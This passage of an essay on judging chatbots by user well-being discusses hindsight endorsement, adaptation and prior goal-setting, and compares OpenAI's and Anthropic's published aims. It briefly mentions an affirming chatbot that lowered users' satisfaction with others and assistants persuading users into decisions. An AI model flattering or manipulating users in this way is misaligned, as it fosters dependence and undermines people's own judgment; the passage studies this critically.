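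People also disagree about what well-being is. Denton and colleagues note that standards differ between cultures, and ask developers to disclose whose welfare they are optimizing, over what period and by which values. The choice of standard already affects how we judge the affirming chatbot in the trials, which improved people's mood after each conversation but lowered their satisfaction with other people. Regret and progress towards one's own goals are easier to defend as measures than a general happiness score, because the user supplies the standard. But they don't fully solve the problem, because a person can make steady progress towards revenge and never regret it.

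The most serious objection to relying on hindsight is that people may come to endorse whatever happened to them. Someone an assistant persuades to move abroad may be glad of it a year later, but might have been just as glad to have stayed. Consistent with this, Luettgau and colleagues found that people who had followed the chatbot's advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, and that the gap was the same for advice about hobbies as for advice about serious problems. The followers may have valued the advice because they had acted on it, but they may also have been more motivated from the start, or have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

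Adaptation also makes real differences harder to measure. If a choice makes a difference of one standard deviation at first and people get used to 90% of it within a year, the number of people needed to detect it rises from 16 per group to about 1,600. Sen's example of the widows is a reason to doubt that a difference stops mattering once people no longer feel it, though a defender of hindsight could argue that it does.

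The best protection is to set the standard beforehand. In the shopping experiment, the customer's requirement existed before the chatbot said anything, so a chatbot couldn't score well by persuading people that they had never needed 8K. An assistant could likewise ask someone who is thinking of moving abroad what would count as success, and return to that answer a year later. People change their goals for good reasons, so the earlier answer shouldn't automatically overrule the later one. But if the two conflict, a designer knows that the person has changed and can look at what part the assistant played.

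### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

Both companies say they don't want to maximize engagement. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it judged ChatGPT less by time spent or clicks than by whether people left having done what they came for. It also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that the product is useful. Under its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, the assistant should help users without flattering them or always agreeing with them. Under the October 2025 version, it should also support people's ties to the world around them and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

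Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It accepts that people will rely on Claude, provided that they would, on reflection, endorse doing so. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve should get a different kind of help. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, so that people come back because it does them good. The constitution also warns against being paternalistic or preachy.

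OpenAI's standard is easier to measure, but Anthropic's is closer to informed preferences. Any company can count how many people come back. But nearly a quarter of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' study wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which makes return visits doubtful evidence of usefulness, at least for conversation. A better question is whether people would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on the model, but answering it requires asking them. Neither company's document sets a figure for regret or well-being that a new model must meet before release.
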